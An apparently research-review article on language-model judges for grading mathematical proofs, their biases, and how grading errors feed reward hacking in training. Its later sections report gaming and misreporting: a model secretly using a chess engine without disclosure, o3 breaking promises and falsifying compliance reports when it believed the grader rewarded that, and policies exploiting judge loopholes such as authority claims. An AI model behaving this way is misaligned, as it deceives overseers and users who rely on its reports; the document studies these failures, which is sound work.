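In October 2025, Ma and colleagues examined the mistakes of their best judge, ProofGrader, which takes the median of five gradings by o3. Its grades were more than a point too high for 10.8% of proofs and more than a point too low for 12.2%, so it did not tend to grade too high overall. They then read 50 solutions on which at least two of the five gradings differed from the expert grade by two points or more.

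Some of the overrated solutions closely followed the structure of the marking scheme, with the expected sections, lemmas and final condition. One was o3's solution to a problem from the 2025 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad (APMO). Like the odd-number proof, it has the right outline but gets the central step wrong. After several correct manipulations, it rewrites a key condition incorrectly and so claims that a range of pairs (a, b) always satisfies the constraint.

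ProofGrader also treated fatal errors as minor gaps. In one solution, the model DeepSeek-R1 reduced a 2024 APMO problem to the claim that a certain expression is never negative, but didn't prove the claim. If the claim were true, a judge could reasonably deduct a little for the missing justification. But the expression is negative for some values, so the claim is false and the whole solution fails. A judge has to test the claim itself to know whether it is merely unproved or false.

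ProofGrader also gave undeserved credit to solutions that used elaborate techniques. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered a 2023 APMO problem with an intricate argument about heights and paths. The argument works only if the paths don't cross and its ordering is consistent, but the solution never checks either condition. Ma and colleagues found that ProofGrader tends to reward technical vocabulary and overall structure in such solutions without checking the conditions that make the method valid.

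Blind judges can make the same mistake on a larger scale. In one proof, for a problem from the 2022 Putnam competition for undergraduates, o3 used an inequality that fails when some of the numbers are too large. A blind judge gave the proof 7 points, while a judge with a reference solution and marking scheme found the flaw and gave it 1. Ma and colleagues looked at the 20 proofs on which these two judges disagreed most, by at least 4 points. In 80% of them, a sophisticated presentation hid a basic logical error.

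Sometimes the marking scheme is at fault. While Ma and colleagues were developing their method for writing schemes, their experts complained that many drafts gave points for merely stating a lemma or formula, and called this the most important problem to fix. A judge that applies such a scheme correctly will still overrate a proof that states the right lemmas without proving any of them.

The model that wrote a proof can also affect its grade. Single gradings by Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated Gemini's own proofs by an average of 1.4 points, but underrated o3's by 0.1. Favouritism can explain only part of this, because judges built on DeepSeek-R1 and o3 also overrated Gemini's proofs, by 1.0 and 0.3 points. Gemini's proofs apparently looked better than they were, and misled Gemini the most.

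Later versions of Gemini seem to give less partial credit, but they agree only slightly better with human graders. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (October 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same proofs 0.34 points higher on average than Gemini 3.1 Pro, partly because it gave some credit to work that the newer model scored at zero. On 90 proofs, the newer model's grades had a correlation of 0.77 with human grades, compared with 0.74 for the older model.

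Wording with no mathematical content can also change grades. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that persuasive sentences often raised the grades that older judge models gave to wrong solutions to math problems.

### Surface features that predict the right verdict

A judge that relies on appearance can still score well on a test if appearance correlates with correctness there. Mahdavi and colleagues demonstrated this on 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus with a rule that involves no mathematics. The rule calls a proof correct only if the text contains three hyphens in a row and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". It was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1.

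A proof's topic and formatting help predict whether it is correct, because language models often get geometry wrong and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with rows of hyphens. A small classifier that could learn such patterns itself reached 75%. A judge trained on these correctness labels could therefore improve its score by learning what a good model's proofs look like.

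Mahdavi and colleagues then trained their Qwen3 judge on labels from the corpus. On the 204 competition proofs, its precision with one prompt rose from 22.9% to 54.0%. To see whether the judge had become better at checking mathematics, they also tested it on 19 hard problems with numerical answers. They collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers for each problem, so the judge could not use the topic or the author's habits to predict which answers were right.

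On this second test, training hardly changed the judge's precision. Of the solutions it accepted, 60.4% had the right answer before training and 62.6% after. But its acceptance rate fell from 67% to 17% for solutions with right answers, and from about 44% to 10% (inferred from the reported figures) for those with wrong answers. Some of the extra rejections may have been deserved, since a right answer can come with an invalid argument. But both rates fell by about the same factor, so the judge had mostly become stricter rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

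## Why a valid proof that differs from the reference can lose marks

Induction is not the only way to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n². Here is a proof without it:

> For every k, 2k − 1 = k² − (k − 1)². So
>
> 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1) = (1² − 0²) + (2² − 1²) + … + (n² − (n − 1)²).
>
> Every square from 1² to (n − 1)² appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel, leaving n² − 0² = n².

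Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum because nearly all the terms cancel. The proof is valid and complete, but the problem's marking scheme follows the induction solution. The telescoping proof has no base case, induction hypothesis or inductive step, so a judge that applies the scheme literally gives it 0 out of 7. The same judge gives 3 points to the invalid "clearly" proof.

A more flexible judge works out what each step in the scheme achieves, then looks for the part of the new proof that achieves the same thing:

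| Step in the scheme | What it achieves | Equivalent in the telescoping proof | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Fixes the starting value | The leftover term 0² is zero | 1 |
| Induction hypothesis | Links each case to the next | Adding the n equations makes the squares cancel | 2 |
| Inductive step | Shows that the next odd number turns one square into the next | 2k − 1 = k² − (k − 1)² | 4 |

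This gives the full 7 points. The last row matches almost exactly, because replacing k with k + 1 gives 2k + 1 = (k + 1)² − k², which is the algebra of the inductive step. The middle row fits less closely, but that doesn't matter for a complete proof, since a judge that has checked every line can award 7 without dividing up the points. It matters more for an incomplete proof. An attempt that proves the equation for 2k − 1 but never adds up the terms would earn 4 points under this mapping, and another judge could reasonably choose a different number.

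### Evidence or template

A reference solution helps a judge by showing one set of steps that is enough to prove the claim, and by providing facts that no valid proof can contradict. It doesn't show that those steps are necessary, but a judge treats them as necessary when it takes points off the telescoping proof for lacking an induction hypothesis.

Ma and colleagues try to prevent this in their main prompt for ProofGrader. They put mathematical validity first and the reference solution last, as "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity". They instruct the judge to match the steps of a different method to checkpoints with the same logical role, and not to deduct points for leaving out a step that the method doesn't need. The experts who graded ProofBench had similar instructions.

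A marking scheme can also list alternative proofs. The solution to the polynomial problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad ends with a lemma that a polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients cannot have roots that are all real and distinct. The reference solution proves this lemma in two ways.

One proof uses Rolle's theorem, which implies that if a polynomial's roots are all real and distinct, so are the roots of its derivative. Differentiating enough times turns the two zero coefficients into the constant and linear ones. Zero is then a double root, which contradicts the roots being distinct. The other proof uses Descartes' rule of signs, which limits the number of real roots by counting sign changes among the coefficients. The scheme gives either proof 2 points if complete and 1 point if partial.

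The scheme credits both methods by name, but the lemma has other proofs. In this problem no root is zero, so one can differentiate until the zero coefficients come right after a nonzero constant term. The squares of the reciprocals of the roots then sum to zero, which is impossible if the roots are real. This argument starts with Rolle's theorem but reaches a different contradiction. A judge that reads the scheme literally will find no line that clearly covers it.

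Schemes written by a language model seem especially likely to follow a single solution. The experts who reviewed drafts for Ma and colleagues noted that partial credit usually followed the official solution. For one problem from the 2024 United States Emergent Mathematicians Olympiad, the official scheme based partial credit on the strength of the bound a contestant proved. The generated scheme instead divided the points among the steps of the official solution. A contestant who proved a useful weaker bound by another method could lose credit even if the judge applied the generated scheme perfectly.

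### Different causes of the same low grade

Suppose a judge gives the telescoping proof 5 out of 7. The grade alone doesn't show what went wrong.

*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) describes two biases that a reference can cause. Solution fixation bias means penalizing a valid answer because it differs from the reference, so a judge with this bias would mark the telescoping proof down for not using induction. Format bias means favoring answers that share the reference's structure or key words. It would lead a judge to mark the telescoping proof down for lacking a passage that looks like an inductive step, and might lead the judge to reward the circular proof for having one.

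Marking schemes can also give points for steps that a new method doesn't need. The telescoping proof never checks n = 1 separately because the general argument covers it. A judge could still deduct the point for the base case.

Finally, a judge may require too much detail, such as a written-out expansion of (k − 1)² or a separate induction to justify the cancellation. This can happen to any valid proof, including one that uses the same method as the reference. Removing the reference would stop a judge from giving it too much weight, but would not make the judge require less detail.

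Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite faulty solutions to Olympiad problems to look more like the official solutions, which served as references. A rewrite counted as a successful attack if the judge located the error in the original version but missed it in the rewritten one. In mathematics, the most successful attacks copied the format of the reference. The researchers suggest that judges treat stock phrases such as "therefore" as signs of quality.

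Attacks that exploited solution fixation succeeded more than 45% of the time against one reasoning model, QwQ-32B. The mathematics test shows that a model can miss errors in a solution that looks familiar and so accept it wrongly. It doesn't measure how many marks a valid proof loses for being different, although a preference for familiar-looking solutions could plausibly cause both problems.

ProofGrader's mistakes give more direct evidence about low grades, because it had both a reference solution and a marking scheme. Ma and colleagues read the proofs it had underrated and found three common causes: it penalized early mistakes that the proof later abandoned, penalized a single flaw twice, or was too strict in demanding small justifications.

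DeepSeek-R1 began a problem from the 2023 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad with incorrect equations, then restarted and gave a valid solution. Human graders look at the final argument in such cases, but ProofGrader also counts the abandoned work and can give a correct proof almost no points. In another case, o3 solved a 2023 USAMO problem with a valid coordinate approach but mislabelled a point, and ProofGrader treated all the later angle and line relations as unjustified.

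None of the three causes is an unfamiliar method. This suggests that comparing proofs too strictly with the reference was not the main reason for ProofGrader's low grades, at least with a prompt that explicitly allowed other methods. But the sample was small, and Ma and colleagues chose proofs on which ProofGrader and the experts gave very different grades, not proofs with unusual methods.

### Strictness without a reference

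The judges in VerifierBench graded without a reference solution, but GPT-5.5-xhigh still rejected 95 valid proofs. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness. The model often treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless choices of notation as serious errors.

These rejections are evidence of strict grading, not of bias toward the reference proof. Some of the model's objections could come from a different standard of detail, since experts disagree about how much a proof may leave out.

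Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs. Kong and colleagues attribute 12 of these rejections to excessive strictness and the other 5 to mismatched interpretations. But this judge also accepted more than twice as many invalid proofs as GPT-5.5-xhigh, so it avoided false rejections largely by being lenient.

Strictness may be a bigger problem on harder mathematics. On 31 doctoral-exam problems, GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted about 53% of the valid proofs, compared with 79% across the whole benchmark. It was the best of the 11 models at writing proofs for these problems. Models that wrote better proofs were generally better at rejecting invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. They also tended to accept fewer valid ones, but that correlation was weaker (−0.49) and could be due to chance with so few models.

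The mix of proofs in a judge's training data also affects its strictness. Kong and colleagues trained their own judge with reinforcement learning and tested it on 94 unseen proofs. Adding more difficult examples, most of them invalid, made the judge better at catching errors but lowered its acceptance of valid proofs from 66.1% to 56.8%, apparently because it had learned that most proofs of this kind fail. Adding about 1,200 repaired, valid proofs then raised acceptance to 81.4%, while the share of invalid proofs it rejected fell only slightly, from 79.8% to 77.0%.

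### What references and marking schemes change

On average, judges do worse without references, although one might expect the opposite if references often led them to penalize valid proofs. In 2025, Ma and colleagues graded the ProofBench solutions with different combinations of materials. The table gives the average error size in points and the bias, which is positive when grades are too high on average and negative when they are too low.

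| Material given to the judge | o3 error | o3 bias | Gemini 2.5 Pro error | Gemini 2.5 Pro bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.68 | +0.92 | 2.11 | +1.50 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 1.91 | +1.29 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 1.14 | +0.15 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 1.34 | +0.63 |

Both models were least accurate when they graded with neither a marking scheme nor a reference solution. A marking scheme helped more than a reference solution, and Gemini did best with the scheme alone.

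The comparison has a complication. The prompt for grading with only a marking scheme also told the judge to follow the scheme exactly, while the prompt for grading with both aids allowed other methods. The lower grades in the third row may therefore come partly from the instructions. A second experiment supports this explanation. The judge received both aids every time, and only the instructions changed:

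| Instructions | o3 error | o3 bias | Gemini 2.5 Pro error | Gemini 2.5 Pro bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 0.96 | −0.01 | 1.34 | +0.63 |
| Minimal | 1.04 | +0.17 | 1.42 | +0.83 |
| Literal | 1.10 | −0.30 | 1.23 | +0.32 |

Switching from flexible to literal instructions lowered the average grade by about 0.3 points for both models. This made o3 less accurate, because its grades were already about right on average, but made Gemini more accurate, because its grades had been too high. Ma and colleagues conclude that stronger judges can apply a scheme flexibly while weaker ones need firmer guidance. A simpler explanation for much of the result may be that literal grading is harsher, which helps a judge that grades too generously.

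For training, the order of the grades matters more than their average, because GRPO compares proofs of the same problem. Literal instructions made the order slightly worse for both models. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two graders rank proofs identically and around 0 when their rankings are unrelated, fell from 0.50 to 0.46 for o3 and from 0.53 to 0.48 for Gemini. The differences are small and based on three proofs per problem, but they show that grades can move closer to the experts' on average without the ranking improving.

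Neither experiment separates proofs that follow the reference from proofs that don't. Some of the 0.3-point drop may come from unfair penalties for using a different method, and some from deserved penalties that the flexible judge didn't give.

### Why the same aids lower some grades and raise others

Ma and colleagues also compared o3's blind grades with its grades when it had both aids. On proofs that experts had scored from 0 to 2, its blind grades were too high by an average of 1.7 points. On proofs that experts had scored from 5 to 7, its grades with both aids averaged 0.8 points higher than its blind grades.

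This pattern makes sense if a blind judge can't estimate how much work a problem requires. It may give a weak proof too much credit for correct calculations that are the easy part, and may deduct a point or two from a strong proof because it can't confirm an unfamiliar step. Blind grades therefore bunch towards the middle. A reference solution shows where the difficulty lies, and a marking scheme shows how much each part is worth, which spreads the grades out again.

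The effect also depended on whether o3 could solve the problem. On problems where o3's own proof scored 2 or less, its blind grades were 1.4 points too high on average. On problems where its own proof scored at least 5, the judge with both aids gave grades 0.9 points higher than the blind judge.

The aids raise the marks of good proofs on average, but they could still lower the marks of some. If most good proofs resemble the reference and gain a point, a few unusual ones could lose several points and the average effect would still be positive.

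A marking scheme helps a judge partly because the human graders used the same one. Ma and colleagues tested this by keeping the reference solution but replacing each scheme with a newly generated one. With o3 as the judge, the average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 when Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written the original schemes, wrote the new ones, and to 1.20 when o3 wrote them. Two reasonable schemes can divide the points differently, so a judge may grade sensibly and still disagree with the experts. But both errors were below 1.33, the error with a reference solution alone, so a scheme probably helps even if the human graders used a different one.

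On Trojan-Bench, Ospanov and colleagues found a smaller benefit from the two aids. Averaged across models, the aids raised the kappa with expert grades by 0.06 when each judge took the most common of 16 grades. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed with the experts better without the aids. Ospanov and colleagues found that such models often couldn't follow the reference solution and made up content instead.

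A reference is useful only to a judge that can understand it. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3.5-9B gave grades that were 3.2 points too high when it had both aids, but only 0.6 points too high when it graded blind.

Trojan-Bench can't show whether references make judges unfair to other methods, because all its solutions are edited reference solutions.

### What happens when the reference is wrong

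Giving a judge a false reference can show how much it relies on the reference. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, using 1,151 physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks. GPT-3.5 had written an answer to each question, and three human markers had graded it. Judges including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro then graded the answers with no solution, with the true solution, or with a deliberately false one.

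The judges' grades were closer to the human grades when they had true reference solutions, and less accurate when they had false ones. Yeadon and colleagues take the drop in accuracy as evidence that the judges deferred to the reference. But the judges still ranked the answers in much the same order as the human markers did.

That result offers limited reassurance about training because the ranking covers answers to different questions, while GRPO needs a correct ranking of several answers to the same question. Most of the questions were also worth only one or two marks, so they give little information about long proofs. And a valid reference proof, unlike a false solution, doesn't contradict a different valid proof.

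Judges do not always follow the reference, however. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges short factual questions with incorrect reference answers and told them to grade by the reference. Many judges relied on their own knowledge instead, and even rejected answers that matched the reference. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference was an unrelated wrong answer, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

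The two studies are compatible if a judge relies on a reference mainly when it is unsure of the answer. A valid proof would then be most likely to lose marks when it uses an unusual method on a hard problem, because the judge is least able to check such a proof independently. GPT-5's result also shows why stronger models may not automatically be safer. Following the reference was correct in Lee and colleagues' test, but it would be a mistake in proof grading if the judge treated the reference proof as the only acceptable one.

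### Matching a proof to several references

One remedy is to give the judge more than one reference. For *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) collected solutions from an online mathematics forum and had Gemini 2.5 Pro group them by their main ideas. To grade a proof, the model finds the group whose sequence of main steps is most similar to the proof's, analyzes a solution from that group, writes a marking scheme based on it, and applies the scheme.

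If the references included a telescoping proof, this procedure would compare the submitted telescoping proof with that one. The judge would no longer have to decide which part of the submission corresponds to an induction hypothesis.

A proof may still differ from every reference, so the RefGrader prompt includes rules for alternative steps. The most important is a "Structural Equivalence Test", which requires a new main step to give an equivalent insight into the problem and lead towards the same type of resolution. The steps that follow must remain valid, and the new step must not contradict key facts in the reference.

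The telescoping proof would probably pass this test even if induction were the only reference, because both depend on the difference between consecutive squares. But another short proof is to write the sum forwards, then backwards underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to 2n, so twice the sum is 2n² and the sum is n². This proof never moves from one square to the next, so it has no clear equivalent of the inductive step. A judge that applied the test literally could reject it even though every line is correct, because the test still defines a good step by its similarity to a reference.

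Another rule gives no marks for an alternative main step unless it is fully developed, even if its central idea is correct. The marking scheme does allow partial credit for incomplete steps in the expected approach, so a half-finished standard proof can score higher than an equally complete alternative.

RefGrader improved overall agreement with human graders. On 385 solutions to 2025 Olympiad problems, after many zero-scoring ones were removed for balance, grading without a reference gave a kappa of 0.36. Adding only the most similar reference raised it to 0.42. The full procedure, in which the model also writes a marking scheme, raised it to between 0.67 and 0.73, depending on how the model wrote the scheme. Most of the improvement came with the marking schemes. The best version gave points for milestones (intermediate statements that a proof establishes) and accepted equivalent statements.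 These overall figures don't show how RefGrader treats a valid proof that matches none of its references.

### What a false rejection does in training

Suppose a policy writes eight proofs of the odd-number formula. Three are valid induction proofs, one is the telescoping proof, and four are invalid. The judge gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The table shows the GRPO advantages in two cases, one where the judge grades every proof correctly and one where its only mistake is rejecting the telescoping proof.

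| Proof | Advantage with correct grades | Advantage with the false rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Each induction proof | +1.00 | +1.29 |
| Telescoping proof | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| Each invalid proof | −1.00 | −0.77 |

Some implementations divide by n − 1 instead of n when calculating the standard deviation, which changes −0.77 to about −0.72. With either divisor, training discourages the telescoping proof exactly as much as the invalid ones. It also encourages induction more than it would with correct grades.

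On a hard problem, the unusual proof may be the only valid one in its group of eight. If the judge fails all eight, the policy learns nothing from the group. If the judge instead passes one invalid proof and fails the other seven, the invalid proof gets an advantage of +2.65 and the valid one gets −0.38.

A single grading mistake has little lasting effect, but mistakes matter when the judge rejects some valid methods more often than others. Suppose every proof a policy writes is valid, with three-quarters using induction and one-quarter telescoping. If the judge accepts 90% of the induction proofs and 50% of the telescoping ones, the average reward is 0.8. Induction proofs earn 0.1 more than that on average, and telescoping proofs earn 0.3 less, so training favors induction even though all the proofs are valid. If the judge rejected 20% of each, neither method would have an advantage.

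A strict judge doesn't necessarily narrow the range of methods a policy uses. If the judge requires too much detail in every proof, the policy may mainly learn to write out trivial steps. The judge would push the policy away from a method only if proofs using that method lost more marks than others. Kong and colleagues' figures for rejected proofs aren't broken down by method, so they don't show whether GPT-5.5-xhigh would do this.

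The experiments in this section also didn't use the judges' grades to train a proof-writing policy, and Ma and colleagues leave training with ProofGrader to future work. The calculations above show the direction in which a biased judge would push a policy, but neither they nor the experiments show how much the policy would narrow before other parts of training limited the change.

A direct test would be to train two copies of the same policy, one with a judge that applies marking schemes literally and one with a judge that accepts equivalent steps. Experts would then check each copy's proofs and count the different valid methods for each problem. RefGrader's way of grouping solutions by their main steps could help with the count. The test would also need a third copy trained on near-perfect grades, because reinforcement learning can narrow a policy even when the judge is fair. If a policy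 completes induction proofs correctly more often than telescoping ones, accurate grades will favor induction too.

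## When a grading error becomes reward hacking

A judge that passes one circular proof of the odd-number formula has made a grading error. Reward hacking happens over a whole training run, when the policy learns to earn higher grades with invalid proofs, even though the grades are meant to measure validity.

Suppose 2% of a policy's proofs are circular at the start of training and 60% are circular at the end. A circular proof from the end may match one from the start word for word, so a single proof can't reveal reward hacking. Detecting it requires comparing the start of the run with the end, and comparing the run with a second one that uses correct grades. If circular proofs become just as common in the second run, the judge's errors are not the cause.

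| Case | What happens | Sign in training |
|---|---|---|
| Random grading error | The judge passes an invalid proof for reasons unrelated to its content | No particular fault becomes more common |
| Ordinary mistake that passes | The policy fails to find a valid proof and the judge misses the fault | None, unless the judge misses that fault regularly |
| Reward hacking | Training makes a fault more common because the judge passes it | Grades rise more than validity does |
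| Reward-seeking | The policy's choices depend on what it believes the judge rewards | Its output changes when that belief changes |

Reward hacking can start from an ordinary mistake. A policy that can't complete an inductive step may write a circular argument regardless of how a judge will read it. If the judge regularly passes such proofs, training reinforces the mistake.

Hou's experiment with flipped verdicts suggested that random errors do little harm. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards. They find that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger can make training stall or collapse. In one experiment they cite, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a set of contest problems, compared with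 75.85% when trained with correct rewards. This tolerance varies between models, though, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers flipped 30%.

### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions. The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the proxy is the reward that training uses. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

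> J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

So the proxy favors π, although π′ is better. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no plan scores higher than another while cleaning fewer rooms, so leaving the kitchen out of the proxy is harmless.

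A proof judge's errors can give a worse policy a higher average reward. Suppose policy A writes a valid proof half the time and otherwise gives up, while policy B writes a valid proof 20% of the time and a polished circular one 80% of the time. If the reward is 1 for each pass, and the judge passes every valid proof and half the circular ones, A averages 0.5 and B averages 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. B scores higher even though it writes fewer than half as many valid proofs.

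Skalse and colleagues prove that hackability is very hard to avoid across all possible policies, including those that act at random. In that setting, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. Other unhackable pairs exist for a finite set of policies, a result that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates in corrected form.

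Almost any fallible judge is therefore hackable in this sense, so knowing that a judge is hackable is little help in predicting what will happen in a particular run. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as conservative. Under it, a judge is hackable if the two rewards rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if training would never move from the better policy to the worse one.

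*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. This outcome-based definition is easier to check, but it leaves out some cases that matter for proof grading. Suppose a policy's share of valid proofs rises from 20% to 25% while the share the judge accepts rises from 30% to 80%. Most of the increase in grades came from invalid proofs, so this is reward hacking in the broader sense used here for proof judges, but the 2024 definition excludes it because the policy improved.

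### Whether the term is well defined

Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, argues that some apparent cheating is a reasonable reading of an unclear task. In an existing test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was told to play chess against a strong program in an evaluation of "your ability". It used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final output. When Hoang replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning", it used the engine in 1 of 10 games. Hoang concludes that the original test didn't distinguish failing to infer an unstated rule from knowingly breaking one.

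In a comment on the post, Brendan Long replies that this doesn't help much in practice, because users can't try many wordings and keep the one that worked; they need to know beforehand that the model will do what they intend. Hoang did find the shorter wordings by testing 41 prompts, then reran the five most promising.

Hoang's experiment also involved no training. The forum post *confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes misspecified-reward exploitation, in which training reinforces behavior that scores well but that the developers didn't want, from task gaming, in which a model cheats on a task described in its prompt. A model can game a task without having been trained on a faulty reward, and a faulty reward can teach behavior other than cheating, such as flattery or overuse of a word. The chess games are task gaming, while a policy that learns from a judge's grades to write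 circular proofs is exploiting a misspecified reward.

Still, Hoang's point about unclear tasks applies to proof grading. If a policy learns to leave out the theorem that the n · n = 3x argument relies on, its proofs have become more concise or less rigorous, depending on the intended reader. Developers can't tell whether a rise in grades is deserved until they settle the standard of proof.

### Whether intent is needed

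A policy can hack a reward without knowing what it is doing, although the words "hacking" and "cheating" suggest otherwise. The GRPO formula uses only the grades, and Skalse and colleagues' definition uses only average rewards. If circular proofs earn above-average grades, training makes them more common whether or not the policy represents a judge at all.

Some models reason about their graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a reward-seeking model as one that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In one transcript, a user asks for an odd number, but stray metadata describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should satisfy the grader and answers 4.

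Højmark and colleagues stress that neither reward-seeking nor reward hacking implies the other. A model can learn a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult software tests, without reasoning about rewards. A reward-seeker can also behave well, because good work often earns the reward.

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that follows its grader acts the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

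The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports the results for two versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from early and late in a training run without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap widened from 16 to 78 points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a compliance report, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also applied their method to models that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. In a test of coding style, this training raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. So although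 reward hacking and reward-seeking are different, training a model to reward-hack can make it more reward-seeking.

A run can count as reward hacking without intent, but intent affects what happens after a fix. If a policy has only learned to write "clearly" in place of an argument, a judge that catches this will stop rewarding it, and training should then weaken the habit. A reward-seeking policy might instead adapt to whatever it predicts the new judge will pass. Højmark and colleagues tested coding and honesty, so their results don't show how common reward-seeking is among models trained to write proofs.

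### Four premises

The argument that grading errors lead to reward hacking has four premises:

1. The judge accepts some faulty pattern.
2. The policy sometimes produces that pattern.
3. Training reinforces it.
4. True quality does not rise with the grade.

A grading error does not always lead to reward hacking. A judge may accept an absurd answer that the policy never writes, or that it writes too rarely or for too little extra reward to learn from. A policy can also collect some undeserved rewards while still improving. In a coding experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly affected accuracy on unseen problems.

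*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) concludes that systematic errors can have any of the three effects in its title, depending on their type. In its arithmetic experiments, as summarized by Gupta and Joshi, the policy ended at 0.6% accuracy when the checker accepted any answer containing the trigger word "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the trigger was "Certainly" at the start of an answer, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, because using it gained too little over the policy's other answers.

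### Which faulty pattern a policy learns first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested the first three premises together by trying to predict, before training, which of a judge's weaknesses a policy would exploit first.

Most of the 14 faulty patterns used were crude, such as a lone opening brace, random characters, the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and a bare claim that the answer is correct. Seven language models acted as judges and compared each answer with a known whole-number answer, so none of these patterns should have passed.

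Lyu and colleagues tested each pattern on each judge with 471 problems, and some patterns passed often. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted the lone brace on 84.7% of the problems but accepted almost nothing else. Another judge, xVerify, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of the problems.

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote these patterns by itself in only 19 of its 174,760 answers, and it exploited none of them in three control runs of 300 training steps, so the second premise failed. Larger or longer runs might give different results, and other policies have found such answers without help. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that a judge accepted.

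Lyu and colleagues then made the patterns more common by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them replaced by examples of each pattern. They used each percentage once for every pattern, across three starting policies. This let them vary how often the policy produced a pattern without changing how often a judge accepted it.

Their prediction uses exposure, which is the product of those two rates. Each training step used 32 problems with 8 answers each, or 256 answers, so the expected number of rewarded answers per step is

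> 256 × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

Take two patterns with rounded rates from their experiments:

| Pattern | Share of answers | Accepted by the judge | Rewarded answers per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority ("After analyzing this problem…") | 2% | 61% | 3.1 |
| Claim that the answer follows from unspecified theorems | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |

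The first pattern collects rewards more than twice as fast as the second, so exposure predicts that the policy will exploit it first, although a test of the judge alone would make the second look more worrying. Lyu and colleagues ran this pairing twice, and the policy exploited the claim of authority first both times, at steps 60 and 50.

They also fitted a formula for the step at which exploitation sets in, which is roughly inversely proportional to exposure. For the rounded rates above, it gives about step 87 for the first pattern and step 243 for the second. Exploitation set in earlier in the real runs because rewarding a pattern makes the policy write it more often, which earns still more rewards.

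The main experiment had 36 runs: 24 with four judges, 9 with three judges held back to test whether the method would generalize, and the 3 controls. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of accepted wrong answers of that type rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs.

| Measure taken before training | Runs in which it named the first exploited pattern |
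|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| How often the judge accepts the pattern | 6 of 12 |
| How often the policy produces it | 2 of 12 |

In 5 of the 12 runs, the first pattern the policy exploited did not rank highest on either rate separately. The runs are not fully independent tests, since they share three starting policies, and fine-tuning on all 14 patterns replaced about a quarter of the policy's examples.

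Lyu and colleagues dealt with both problems in six further runs. Each had its own starting policy and only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of the single rates predicted different winners, and recorded their predictions before training. Exposure predicted the winner correctly in all six runs. In another four runs, they blocked one pattern with a rule, and exposure correctly predicted the new winner in three.

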